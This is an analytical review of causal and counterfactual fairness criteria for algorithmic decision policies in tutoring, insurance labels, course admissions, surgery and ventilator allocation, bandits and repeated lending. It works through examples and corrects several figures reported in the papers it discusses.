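Suppose tutoring raised group 1's pass rate to 0.8 instead of 0.5. Group 0 would then be ahead by 0.1 without tutoring and behind by 0.1 with it. If the school tutored half of each group, both groups would have a pass rate of 0.5. If it tutored everyone, the rates would be 0.7 and 0.8. Tutoring half of each group is fair in both ways, but it withholds help from half of the pupils and leaves both groups worse off than tutoring everyone would. This can happen because the required share, d₀ / (d₀ − d₁), depends only on the gaps between the groups and not on how much the action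 helps them.

Bian and colleagues also state that a doubly fair policy, if one exists, is unique. This is wrong if the attribute has no effect under either action. Both gaps are then zero, the formula for the share divides by zero, and every policy that treats the groups alike is doubly fair. If men and women over 60 fared equally well under each risk label, an insurer could give all of these customers whichever label earned it the most. The mistake makes the two kinds of fairness seem more restrictive than they are.

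### Searching for the least unfair policies

Exact equality for every covariate profile is rarely possible, so Bian and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of it. Under equal opportunity, the two measures are

Δ₁ = E[ (π(1, X) − π(0, X))² ]  
Δ₂ = E[ (f^π(1, X) − f^π(0, X))² ]

for actions and outcomes. They look for policies that no other policy dominates on these two measures, and choose the one with the highest value. The search works as follows:

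1. Pick a weight α between 0 and 1, and find the policies with the lowest value of max{ αΔ₁, (1 − α)Δ₂ }.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the lowest sum Δ₁ + Δ₂.
3. Repeat with other weights, and collect the results.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value from this collection.

A simpler search would minimise the weighted sum αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂, but it can miss some undominated policies. Bian and colleagues illustrate this with three policies. They report these scores, which are average gaps without the squares:

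| The policy acts if | Action gap | Outcome gap | Weighted sum, α = ½ | Larger weighted gap, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| X = 1 or group = 1 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| group = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The middle policy has the lowest score in the last column, but no choice of α gives it the lowest weighted sum. This is because, on a graph of the two gaps, it lies above the straight line between the other two policies. That line is at 0.62 where the action gap is 0.4.

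However, the reported gap of 0.5 for the last policy should be 0.9. The outcome in this example is group + X + 0.4 × action − 0.5 × action × group. Under the last policy, group 1 always gets the action and can expect 0.9 + X, while group 0 never gets it and can expect X. With the correct figure, the last policy is the worst on both measures, and weighted sums can find the other two. Bian and colleagues also say that the middle policy has the highest value, but its average outcome is 1.17, compared with 1.19 for the first policy.

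Weighted sums can still miss policies in other cases, but only if the decision-maker can't choose between policies at random. With the scores in the table, using the first policy 60% of the time and the last 40% of the time would give an action gap of 0.4 and an outcome gap of at most 0.62, which is better than the middle policy.

A more serious problem is that the method considers value only after discarding policies that are dominated on the two measures of unfairness. Suppose the school has enough tutors for everyone and uses this search with its original pass rates. It could equalise pass rates at 0.5 by tutoring all of group 1 and half of group 0. It could also equalise them at 0.3 by tutoring a third of group 1 and nobody in group 0. The second policy dominates the first because its difference in treatment is smaller, a third instead of a half, so the search discards the first. No undominated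 policy tutors anyone in group 0, and the best of them gives both groups a pass rate of 0.3. The school would leave most of its tutors idle, although tutoring everyone would give pass rates of 0.7 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1.

### Risk labels for Belgian drivers

Bian and colleagues tested their method on 18,276 records of Belgian motor insurance, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The action was to label a customer high-risk or low-risk. In the records, they counted customers as high-risk if they scored above 5 on the 0-to-22 scale insurers use to reward careful drivers. The covariates were the number of claims, the customer's age, the coverage plan, the length of cover and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet.

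They compared the result with a method that minimises one measure of unfairness at a time, which Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, had proposed. They also adapted it to minimise a weighted sum of both measures. These are the results under equal opportunity:

| Policy | Value to the insurer | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
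| Both kinds of fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The policy that aimed for both kinds of fairness removed most of the difference in labels between men and women with the same covariates. It reduced outcome unfairness by 84%, but this is a squared measure, so the typical gap in welfare fell by about 60%. Each single-criterion method did better on its own criterion. The policy with both aims had the highest value of the four constrained policies, though it beat the weighted sum by only 0.01.

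The insurer's reward was 0.78 lower than under the highest-value policy, a drop that Bian and colleagues call a modest reduction in revenue. They define a customer's welfare as the negative of the insurer's reward, so customers gained exactly what the insurer lost. By this definition, any policy that costs the insurer money would make the average customer better off, whether or not it is fair.

The data contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula:

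premium = min( 500 × coverage + 100 × claims / duration + 20 × gender, 5000 )

Coverage is one of three plans, and gender could be 0 for women and 1 for men. The insurer's reward is the premium minus the customer's claims. The formula builds in a surcharge for one sex, which accounts for part of the unfairness that the method is then meant to remove.

The risk label doesn't appear in the formula, so a customer who gets a different label still pays the same premium. If the label seems to affect welfare, that is only because drivers who already had high scores differ from other drivers in the size of their claims. The experiment shows that the algorithm can reduce the two measures on realistic data, but not what would happen to men and women if a real insurer changed their labels.

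### Places on an entrepreneurship course

The second dataset covers 335 North American undergraduates who applied for entrepreneurship training, 89 of them women. The programme admitted 179 applicants, including 50 women. The outcome was whether an applicant worked in the start-up sector immediately afterwards, and the covariates were the interview score, earlier entrepreneurial activity and the rank of the applicant's school.

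Without a limit on places, admitting everyone was the policy with the highest estimated value, and it was also perfectly fair in its actions. Bian and colleagues therefore limited admissions to the original 179.

| Policy | Share working in start-ups | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Both kinds of fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Action fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
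| Outcome fairness only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The policy with both aims would remove most of the difference in admissions between men and women with the same covariates, and would only slightly reduce the number of applicants who work in start-ups, from 77 to about 74 of 335. But the policy that aimed only for action fairness did better on both measures of unfairness, so it dominates the policy with both aims by Bian and colleagues' definition.

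The likely reason is that Bian and colleagues also accept policies that come close to the lowest unfairness, to avoid discarding good ones because of noisy estimates. If they used the same formula for this margin as in the insurance analysis, it was about 0.26 here, compared with 0.05 for the much larger insurance dataset. The chosen policy's two unfairness scores add up to only 0.15, so a margin of 0.26 would admit policies that were clearly less fair than the best available. The search then picked a valuable one. This was probably better for applicants, since the dominating policy would send only about 50 of them into start-ups.

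Even the policy with both aims leaves a typical gap of about 24 percentage points (the square root of 0.06) between the chances of men and women with the same covariates. This estimate depends on a model of how admission affects women, which Bian and colleagues had to fit with data on 50 women who were admitted and 39 who were not.

Both tables also omit an obvious comparison, the most valuable policy that ignores gender. This policy would have no action unfairness under equal opportunity, and Bian and colleagues point out that it is easy to find. The policy in the table that aims only for action fairness may have a lower value, because Viviano and Bradic's method selects the fairest policy rather than the most valuable fair one. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop from 0.23 to 0.15 comes from treating men and women alike.

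### Putting welfare before fairness

Viviano and Bradic reverse Bian and colleagues' order of priorities. They first find the policies under which neither group's welfare can rise without lowering the other's, then choose the fairest of these. They compare this to the medical principle "first do no harm".

Viviano and Bradic begin their argument for this order by noting that if unfairness is the difference between the groups' gains from a treatment, a programme that treats nobody is perfectly fair. Their method never chooses this policy when the treatment helps people, because another policy would make at least one group better off without harming the other.

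When the school has enough tutors for everyone, their method tutors all pupils. This is the only efficient policy, so the measure of unfairness makes no difference. When there are tutors for half of the pupils, every policy that uses all the tutors is efficient, so the measure of unfairness determines who gets them. To produce equal gains, the school must tutor 43% of group 0 and 57% of group 1. This raises both pass rates by 17 points, to 0.47 and 0.37, and leaves the original 10-point gap unchanged. If the school instead measured unfairness by the final pass rates, it would choose the equal-outcomes policy from the opening section, with both rates at 0.41.

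The decision-maker can choose other measures, such as the difference between the groups' treatment rates or whether people would gain by misstating their group. For example, a pupil in group 1 who would do better under the rule for group 0 has a reason to misreport their group.

Viviano and Bradic find the efficient policies by maximising a weighted average of the two groups' welfare, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₀, for many values of α, where W₁ and W₀ are the groups' average gains compared with treating nobody. They then optimise again to find the least unfair policy among those that come close to one of these maxima. They prove that, for the measures above, this policy's excess unfairness over the fairest efficient policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data, so halving the excess takes about four times as many people.

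This approach does not guarantee a group any particular level of fairness. If only one policy is efficient, the school has to use it, however unequal the results. Viviano and Bradic's method lets legislators rule out policies that cause inequalities they consider unacceptable before the search begins, but the chosen policy is then efficient only among those that remain.

### Raising the group that does worst

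Frauen and colleagues compare the average results of whole groups, so a disadvantage for people with one set of covariates can be offset by an advantage for others in the same group. This makes equality easier to achieve than under Bian and colleagues' criteria, which require it for every set of covariates. It also means women who drive little could subsidise women who drive a lot without affecting the measure.

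Frauen and colleagues combine limits on these averages with their strict version of action fairness. One neural network condenses a person's covariates into a few numbers. From these numbers, a second network predicts the attribute and a third predicts the outcome. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer predict the attribute but the third can still predict the outcome reasonably well. The policy then uses only the condensed numbers.

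They tested this on 3,000 simulated records from a lending problem:

| Policy | Average value | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, no fairness limit | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Action fairness and a penalty for unequal results | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness alone removed almost all of group 0's gain from the unrestricted policy and very little of group 1's. Max-min fairness then restored group 0's result by halving group 1's. In the table from Frauen and colleagues, the worst-off group got 0.73, against 0.74 under the unrestricted policy, although their text says it got more. The difference is within the margin of error. Under the unrestricted policy, which lets the lender use the attribute, group 0 did just as well and group 1 did twice as well.

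Max-min fairness produced equal results here, and Frauen and colleagues prove that it must do so under conditions of this kind. Action fairness forces the lender to use one rule for both groups. If changing that rule would help the worse-off group, a max-min policy would leave it unchanged only if the change pushed the other group below the first.

Another experiment used data from Oregon, which in 2008 offered free health insurance to around 30,000 low-income, uninsured adults. To lower people's medical costs, the learned policies decide who should get the insurance. The value was 0.101 for men and 0.165 for women under the unrestricted policy, 0.100 and 0.157 with action and max-min fairness, and 0.093 and 0.160 with action fairness alone. The differences between policies are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, so it is unclear which policy is best for men.

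*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) limits the difference between two groups' average rewards and suggests setting the limit at the difference under the old policy. A new policy then can't widen the gap. This is a modest goal, but a decision-maker can always meet it by keeping the old policy.

### Learning which actions are fair while using them

All these methods learn from old records. A bandit algorithm learns from the people it is making decisions about, so it may treat some of them unfairly before it has learned enough to avoid doing so. Some fair bandit algorithms constrain only decisions. For example, *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (November 2026) requires that people with similar covariates have similar chances of receiving each action.

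*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2021) presents an algorithm that recommends items to customers who arrive one at a time. Each customer's expected reward must be nearly the same as it would be if their sensitive attribute were different, although the recommended item may change. The algorithm chooses only among items estimated with high confidence to meet this requirement, so with high probability every round is fair.

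This guarantee assumes that a safe policy exists, meaning one that stays within the limit in all rounds. Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, doubt that an algorithm could find such a policy before it has any data, since fairness depends on rewards that it has yet to learn. They allow violations and limit their total instead. For each decision d, they compare a person's expected reward with the reward the same decision would bring if the attribute were different:

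| E[ Y | d, s, x ] − E[ Y | d, s′, x ] | ≤ τ

This differs from equalising outcomes across a whole policy, because a small gap in one decision can't offset a large gap in another. In the school, the gap between the groups is 0.2 with tutoring and 0.1 without it. If τ is 0.15 and the limit applies to every decision, the school couldn't tutor anyone, although tutoring helps both groups. Chen and colleagues' limit on the total lets gaps below τ offset gaps above it, so the school could tutor half of its pupils, for an average gap of 0.15. But meeting the limit on the total doesn't protect each individual.

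Chen, Tian and Quinn's follow-up, *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets separate limits on the attribute's direct effect on the reward, its indirect effect through mediators, and spurious differences due to common causes.

An algorithm never observes the reward a person would have had with a different attribute. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, prove that this can make learning impossible. They construct two worlds in which each action produces the same observable rewards in both, but an action that is fair in one is unfair in the other. An algorithm therefore can't learn which world it is in, however much data it collects. In at least one of them, the reward it loses compared with the best fair choice, plus its excess unfairness, must average at least 1/8 per person, where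 the highest reward is 1. Similarly, if all customers were women, their purchases alone couldn't show how men would have responded.

Chen and colleagues (2025) make no assumption that rules this out. Huh and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the observed data, across all actions together, vary enough to reveal every relevant effect. Learning is then possible but slow. In the worst case, the combined loss grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of people. At that rate, with a thousand times as many people, the combined loss is a hundred times as large, so the average loss per person falls to a tenth.

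The slow rate comes from actions that are useful only for learning. In one of the constructed examples, a profitable action may or may not be fair, and a safe action earns slightly less. Only a third action, which earns much less, reveals whether the profitable one is fair, so an algorithm has to use it on enough people to find out. Huh and colleagues' algorithms begin by choosing actions at random and later use what they have learned. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, these algorithms had less excess unfairness than earlier methods, some of which earned more than the best fair policy by choosing unfair actions. The fairness limit does not protect people who arrive during the random phase, and what the algorithm learns from those people benefits later arrivals.

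## Choosing patients for surgery by how much they would benefit

A hospital that can't operate on all its cancer patients has to choose among them. Two patients might deserve the same chance of surgery if it would benefit them equally, whatever their sex. This idea limits decisions, as procedural fairness does, but applying it requires knowing how decisions affect outcomes. It therefore falls between procedural fairness and outcome fairness.

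### Equal chances for people whom surgery would affect alike

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, define who is alike by their potential outcomes. If the outcome is survival for two years, there are four groups of patients, which Plecko and Bareinboim name as follows:

| | Would die without surgery | Would survive without surgery |
|---|---|---|
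| Would survive with surgery | Helped | Safe |
| Would die with surgery | Doomed | Harmed |

Principal fairness requires men and women in the same group to have the same chance of surgery:

P( D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), man ) = P( D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), woman )

D is 1 if the hospital operates. The chance of surgery may differ between groups, so the hospital could operate on 90% of helped patients and 10% of doomed ones.

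Imai and Jiang's own example is a judge who detains or releases people before trial, where the outcome is whether they commit a new crime. In their hypothetical figures, the judge detains 80% of those who would offend whether detained or released, 20% of those who would not offend either way, and half of everyone else. These rates are the same for racial groups A and B, so the judge is principally fair. But the judge detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B, because a larger share of group A would offend either way and a smaller share would never offend.

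Imai and Jiang see an advantage over counterfactual fairness in that their criterion depends on what would have happened after another decision, not on what someone would have been like with another race. The two criteria can also conflict. In one of their examples, two groups have the same mix of potential outcomes, and a rule with a higher cut-off for one group is principally fair because it selects 36% of each. A common cut-off would remove the attribute's effect on the decision, but would select 84% of one group and 36% of the other.

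### Why the best rule misses half of the women it could save

Plecko and Bareinboim use an example about cancer surgery to argue against principal fairness. Half of the patients are men, and a biopsy measures the severity of each patient's illness from 0 to 1. Men tend to be more severely ill. The share of men with a severity below w is w², and the share of women is 1 − (1 − w)².

Each patient also has an unmeasured resilience, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a severity of 0.6, patients survive without surgery if their resilience is above 0.62, and with surgery if it is above 0.42. Surgery therefore saves the 20% of these patients whose resilience is between 0.42 and 0.62. Among patients with severity w, it saves a fraction w/3 of both men and women. Surgery harms no one in the equations, although Plecko and Bareinboim's description mentions some harmed patients.

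Suppose the hospital can operate on half of its patients. To save the most lives, it should operate on everyone with a severity above one half:

men: 1 − 0.5² = 75%  
women: (1 − 0.5)² = 25%

To find the rates among patients whom surgery would save, we weight each severity by the chance that surgery saves such a patient. This chance is proportional to w, and severity has density 2w among men and 2(1 − w) among women. Integrating from one half to 1 and dividing by the integral from 0 to 1 gives

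men: (7/12) / (2/3) = 7/8  
women: (1/6) / (1/3) = 1/2

The hospital therefore operates on seven in eight of the men it could save but only half of the women it could save. This violates principal fairness, although the rule ignores sex and treats equally ill patients alike. The gap arises because the women it could save tend to be less ill, and surgery would save few of the less ill patients, only one in ten at a severity of 0.3.

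Identifying the patients who would benefit from surgery requires knowing both potential outcomes, with and without the operation, but clinicians never see both. A patient who survives an operation may have been helped by it or may have survived without it, depending on their resilience, which isn't recorded.

Under full principal fairness, no policy based on severity and sex can save more people here than a lottery. The criterion requires the rates of surgery among the helped, the safe and the doomed to all match between men and women. For each sex, these three rates depend on only two numbers, the share of patients who get surgery and their average severity. All three rates can match only if helped, safe and doomed patients have the same chance of surgery. This result is an extreme case of the theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues that many causal criteria almost always lead to dominated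 policies.

### Equal chances at equal benefit

Plecko and Bareinboim propose to compare patients by something clinicians can estimate. The benefit Δ is the chance of survival with surgery minus the chance without it, for patients with the same recorded characteristics. It equals the share of such patients who are helped minus the share who are harmed. Benefit fairness requires, for every level of benefit δ,

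P( D = 1 | Δ = δ, man ) = P( D = 1 | Δ = δ, woman )

Their algorithm finds the best policy that meets this requirement:

1. Estimate each patient's benefit from all recorded characteristics, including sex.
2. If there are enough surgeons, operate on everyone with a positive benefit.
3. Otherwise, rank patients by benefit and find the level at which the operations run out.
4. Operate on everyone above that level.
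5. Distribute the remaining operations by lot among patients exactly at that level, with the same odds for men and women.

If the hospital can do 50 operations, and 40 patients have a benefit above 0.2 while 20 have a benefit of exactly 0.2, each of those 20 gets a one-in-two chance of surgery.

The requirement doesn't reduce the expected number of survivors, which is the number who would survive with no surgery at all plus the sum of the benefits of the patients who get surgery. Giving an operation to someone with a lower benefit reduces that sum, but moving it between patients with equal benefits leaves the sum unchanged. A fair lottery for the last places among patients with equal benefits therefore saves as many people, on average, as giving those places only to men.

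Benefit fairness is a minimal requirement, as Plecko and Bareinboim themselves say. In the school from the opening section, tutoring helps group 0 more than group 1. No pupil in one group benefits exactly as much as a pupil in the other, so benefit fairness allows the school to give all its scarce tutoring hours to group 0. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* adapts benefit fairness to repeated decisions by defining benefit as the gain in a person's qualifications.

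### When the benefit itself may be unfair

Surgery raises the chance of survival by an average of 2/9 for men and 1/9 for women. Plecko and Bareinboim want clinicians to know the causes of this gap before deciding whether it is acceptable. A second algorithm splits both this gap and the gap in surgery rates into a direct effect of sex, an indirect effect through mediators such as severity, and a spurious part from variables that are associated with sex but not caused by it. In the example, both gaps are entirely indirect, because women are less severely ill.

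The clinicians in the example find that women have regular screening tests, so doctors diagnose them earlier. The clinicians consider the resulting difference in benefit unfair. Causal benefit fairness then requires them to remove the effect that sex has on benefit through screening and earlier diagnosis, and to give patients with equal adjusted benefits equal chances of surgery.

To make the adjustment, they match percentiles, as Zhang and colleagues do for pain reports. A woman with a severity of 0.4 is more ill than 64% of women, and a man who is more ill than 64% of men has a severity of 0.8. Her adjusted benefit is therefore 0.8/3 = 0.27, twice her actual benefit of 0.13. The general formula is

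adjusted benefit of a woman = ⅓ · √( 1 − (1 − w)² )

Plecko and Bareinboim set the cut-off at ¼, which selects 44% of each sex. To operate on half of each sex, the hospital needs a cut-off of about 0.236. The woman in the example then gets surgery and a man with a severity of 0.7 does not, although surgery would raise his chance of survival by 23 percentage points and hers by 13.

Their other method, which they call utilitarian, uses patients' actual benefits and limits the difference between men's and women's rates of surgery. If regulators allow a difference of 20 percentage points, the hospital lowers the men's rate from 75% to 60% and raises the women's from 25% to 40%. To do this, it operates on men whose benefit is at least 0.21 and women whose benefit is at least 0.12.

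We can use the equations to compare these rules with a lottery and with a rule that equalises the rates only among patients whom surgery would save. In each case the hospital operates on half of its patients.

| Rule | Surgery, men / women | Surgery among those it would save, men / women | Extra survivors per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit | 75% / 25% | 88% / 50% | 12.5 |
| Difference of at most 20 points | 60% / 40% | 75% / 69% | 12.2 |
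| Equal rates among those surgery would save | 57% / 43% | 72% / 72% | 12.0 |
| Adjusted benefit | 50% / 50% | 65% / 79% | 11.6 |
| Lottery | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 8.3 |

Giving men and women the same rate of surgery leads to about one more death per 100 patients. It also reverses the gap between men and women among patients whom surgery would save. Closing that gap alone adds only half a death per 100 patients, so the large number of extra deaths under full principal fairness comes from also requiring equal rates among safe and doomed patients.

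Plecko and Bareinboim prove that the adjusted rule is the best possible in the counterfactual world, where women would be as ill as men. The table shows that other rules save more real patients. The utilitarian method is guaranteed to give the best actual survival among policies that either keep the difference in rates within the limit or treat everyone in the disadvantaged group who would benefit. The two methods select the same patients if the adjustment never changes the order of patients within each sex and the limit equals the difference in rates under the adjusted rule.

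The example is a weak argument for adjusting benefits. Women benefit less from surgery because screening has already helped them, and the adjustment takes operations from men whose cancer was diagnosed late. The argument would be stronger if women benefited less because the hospital gave them worse aftercare. But the adjustment would still give operations to patients who benefit less from them, and the hospital could improve the aftercare instead.

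### Ventilators in a Boston hospital

Plecko and Bareinboim also applied their algorithms to the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. They left out patients whom doctors had put on a ventilator on arrival. Doctors ventilated 10.6% of the others within 48 hours. The outcome was a score based on oxygen saturation over the following three hours. Patients with a saturation of at least 97% scored 0, and the rest scored minus the square of their shortfall in percentage points, so a patient at 93% scored −16.

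Men were 2.2 percentage points more likely than women to get a ventilator, and 1.6 points of this gap were a direct effect of sex. Plecko and Bareinboim sorted patients into ten bands by estimated benefit, and in every band women were less likely than men to get a ventilator.

The new policy kept the number of ventilators the same. It gave them to the 10% of patients with the highest estimated benefits, and to 60% of the men and 60% of the women in the next 1%. This reduced the difference between the sexes to 0.9 points, and most of what remained was because men were more severely ill. Removing the direct effect of sex from the benefit reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

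These results describe who would get ventilators under the new policies, but Plecko and Bareinboim don't estimate the policies' effect on oxygen levels or survival. Their benefit estimates also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' recovery. If doctors ventilated patients because of warning signs that nobody recorded, the estimates could be badly wrong.

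*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) shows how much the estimation method can matter. It compares a naive method with one based on marginal treatment effects, which allows for unrecorded reasons why people take up a treatment. The two methods' estimates of who would be worst off without treatment were strongly correlated (0.878), but their estimates of who would gain most were almost uncorrelated (0.003). The methods led to different decisions for 25.8% of people.

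Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, are more optimistic about data from randomised trials. To estimate the benefit in every subgroup with an error of at most ε, a trial needs a sample proportional to 1/ε². They prove that, for natural distributions of benefits, a sample proportional to 1/ε is enough to choose whom to treat nearly optimally, because rough estimates are sufficient for that choice. With an error of 0.1, that is roughly a tenth as many people. But their result concerns the total benefit. If the errors near the cut-off mostly work against women, the total may hardly change while women lose their equal chance of treatment.

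### Patients helped and patients harmed

A treatment's average benefit can hide deaths that it causes. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments with the same average benefit. One harms nobody, while the other kills 10% of patients, all of whom would have recovered without it. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, cite a treatment that has the same average effect on men and women but is safe only for women, so benefit fairness would give both sexes the same chance of receiving it.

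Imai and his co-authors therefore want decision-makers to be able to take both potential outcomes into account. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022), a doctor who follows the principle "do no harm" gives more weight to killing a patient than to failing to save one. If saving a patient is worth g and killing one costs l, then

value of treating = g × benefit − (l − g) × share harmed − cost of treatment

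When l equals g and treatment costs the same for everyone, this ranks patients by benefit, as Plecko and Bareinboim do. If a death caused by treatment counts twice as much as a life saved, a treatment that saves 20% of patients and kills 10% has zero value before subtracting its cost, even though it raises average survival by ten percentage points.

Even a perfect trial doesn't reveal what share of patients surgery harms. Suppose 50% of patients survive with surgery and 40% without it. Surgery might save 10% and harm nobody, or save 50% and kill 40%. Plecko and Bareinboim use this example to prove that it's impossible to determine from data alone whether a policy is principally fair. Imai and Jiang assume monotonicity, which here means that surgery never kills anyone who would otherwise have survived. Under that assumption, surgery saves exactly 10% of patients. Plecko and Bareinboim reply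 that surgery has known risks, so the assumption may be false, and that even if it were true, clinicians couldn't identify the patients who are helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues drop the assumption and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. When they applied this method to a heart-catheter test, the resulting policies varied considerably with the weights and with the policy they used for comparison.

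Koch and Imai have since shown when such weights can be used without knowing the share harmed. For a choice between two options, every loss that ordinary data can identify ranks policies in the same way as some loss based only on what actually happens. If surgery never harms anyone and the outcome is survival or death, the same is true of every possible loss. So for yes-or-no decisions, the extra weight on harm can change the ranking only when the data don't determine the amount of harm. With three options, such as release, supervision and detention, a judge can penalise unnecessarily harsh decisions in a way that data can identify but that no loss based only on what actually happens can reproduce.

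Critics also doubt that the weights make sense. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a choice between two guns, one that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 players, switching to the safer gun saves 6 and kills 5 who would have lived. Someone who gives a life saved half the weight of a life lost would refuse to switch. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) adds that ranking treatments by harm can produce a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

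Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer that such preferences are consistent if they apply to complete sets of potential outcomes, and that they become circular when people compare only the outcomes that occur. They also apply the roulette numbers to bail, supposing that cash bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to impose it because the state would be causing the harm.

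Surgery seems closer to the roulette example than to the bail example, because patients who don't know which group they belong to have good reason to prefer the option with the higher chance of survival. This favours ranking patients by benefit. The bail example is more persuasive because people don't choose to be detained.

### Measuring principal fairness in courts and schools

Principal fairness may be more useful for judging existing decisions than for designing new ones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and their co-authors analysed a trial that gave a judge a risk score in some cases and not in others. Among arrestees who would respond in the same way to harsher or milder decisions, the judge seemed more likely to require cash bail from men than from women, even without the score. The score appeared to widen this gap, most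 clearly when the outcome studied was new violent crime. It had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men. The data were preliminary, and the estimates assume that the records contain everything relevant that the judge knew.

*Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) studies Dutch schools, where primary teachers recommend a secondary-school track. If a pupil then does better than expected on a national test, the teacher has to consider a higher track. The study compares pupils who just reached the required score with pupils who missed it by one point. Reaching the score led teachers to upgrade at least 6% of the pupils who would finish a higher track only if a teacher recommended it, and at least 7% of those who could not finish the higher track at all.

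Ichino and colleagues studied nearly 200,000 pupils in eight tracks but could say only that between 4% and 68% of pupils needed the recommendation to finish a higher track. To measure fairness, they had to assume their data included all the information teachers used, which would be false if teachers also considered behaviour in class.

On that assumption, teachers who saw the scores upgraded immigrant pupils more often than other pupils with the same potential outcomes. They also favoured pupils from poorer families in the vocational tracks, but upgrade rates did not differ significantly between girls and boys. Ichino and colleagues call the recommendations fairer for immigrant and poorer pupils. Principal fairness, however, counts a difference in either direction as unfair. Below the required score there was almost no difference, because teachers rarely upgraded anyone. The upgrades make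 the system fairer only if teachers' first recommendations had placed these pupils too low. This measure can't show whether they did, because it covers only the upgrades. Among pupils who could not finish the higher track, teachers also upgraded immigrants more often, and the upgraded pupils later had to change tracks.

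## Lending over many rounds and the growth of group differences

A bank may deal with the same borrower for decades. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it, so today's decision affects which loans the borrower can get later. A rule that treats applicants with the same score the same way can therefore preserve or widen a gap between two groups.

### How a lender can widen a gap without meaning to

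Suppose a repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 100. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers gain points on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds.

Suppose 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone else has a 60% chance. The bank lends only to the safer borrowers, who gain 35 points on average. Group 0's average score rises by 21 points and group 1's by 10.5, so one round adds 10.5 points to the gap between the groups.

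A regulator might respond by requiring equal approval rates. If group 1 makes up a fifth of applicants, the cheapest way for the bank to comply is to approve another 30% of group 1. These borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying and lose 10 points each on average. Group 1's average rises by 7.5 points, less than it would have without the requirement, and the gap grows by 13.5.

Liu, Dean and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of one round of lending. Jabbari and Wang build on that model in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026). They summarise it as showing that repeatedly enforcing equal approval rates can stop a group's progress and widen disparities, sometimes more than maximising profit does.

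Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, modeled the feedback with a Markov decision process. The state is the bank's estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying, which changes after every repayment or default. A refusal can also lower the estimate, because the applicant may turn to more expensive lenders. Wen and colleagues wanted white applicants and a combined group of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants to get loans equally often over time, within a tolerance of 0.1.

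| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in how often the groups get loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, no fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores feedback | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that allows for feedback | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance for every applicant | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Fairness cost the simulated bank very little. A real bank's costs could be quite different, because Wen and colleagues used real credit scores for only part of the model and chose several other values by hand, including the harm done by refusing a loan.

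They also prove that the bank can always lend to the groups equally often by offering everyone the same chance of a loan, but that there may be no policy that equalises results which also depend on people's circumstances.

### Two rounds of lending without looking at the group

In *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024) ask whether a lender can close a gap between groups while limiting its use of the sensitive attribute. They call a policy fair in the long term if, at a chosen later round, the attribute has no causal effect on people's characteristics, such as their credit scores.

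To close the gap, the bank's decisions have to offset the effects that group membership has through other routes. For example, a poor start in life can lower a person's first score, which then carries over into the next. Barring group membership from directly affecting decisions removes one way to offset these effects. Hu and colleagues conclude from the causal graph that long-term fairness "may not always be achievable", and they leave the question of when it is achievable to future research.

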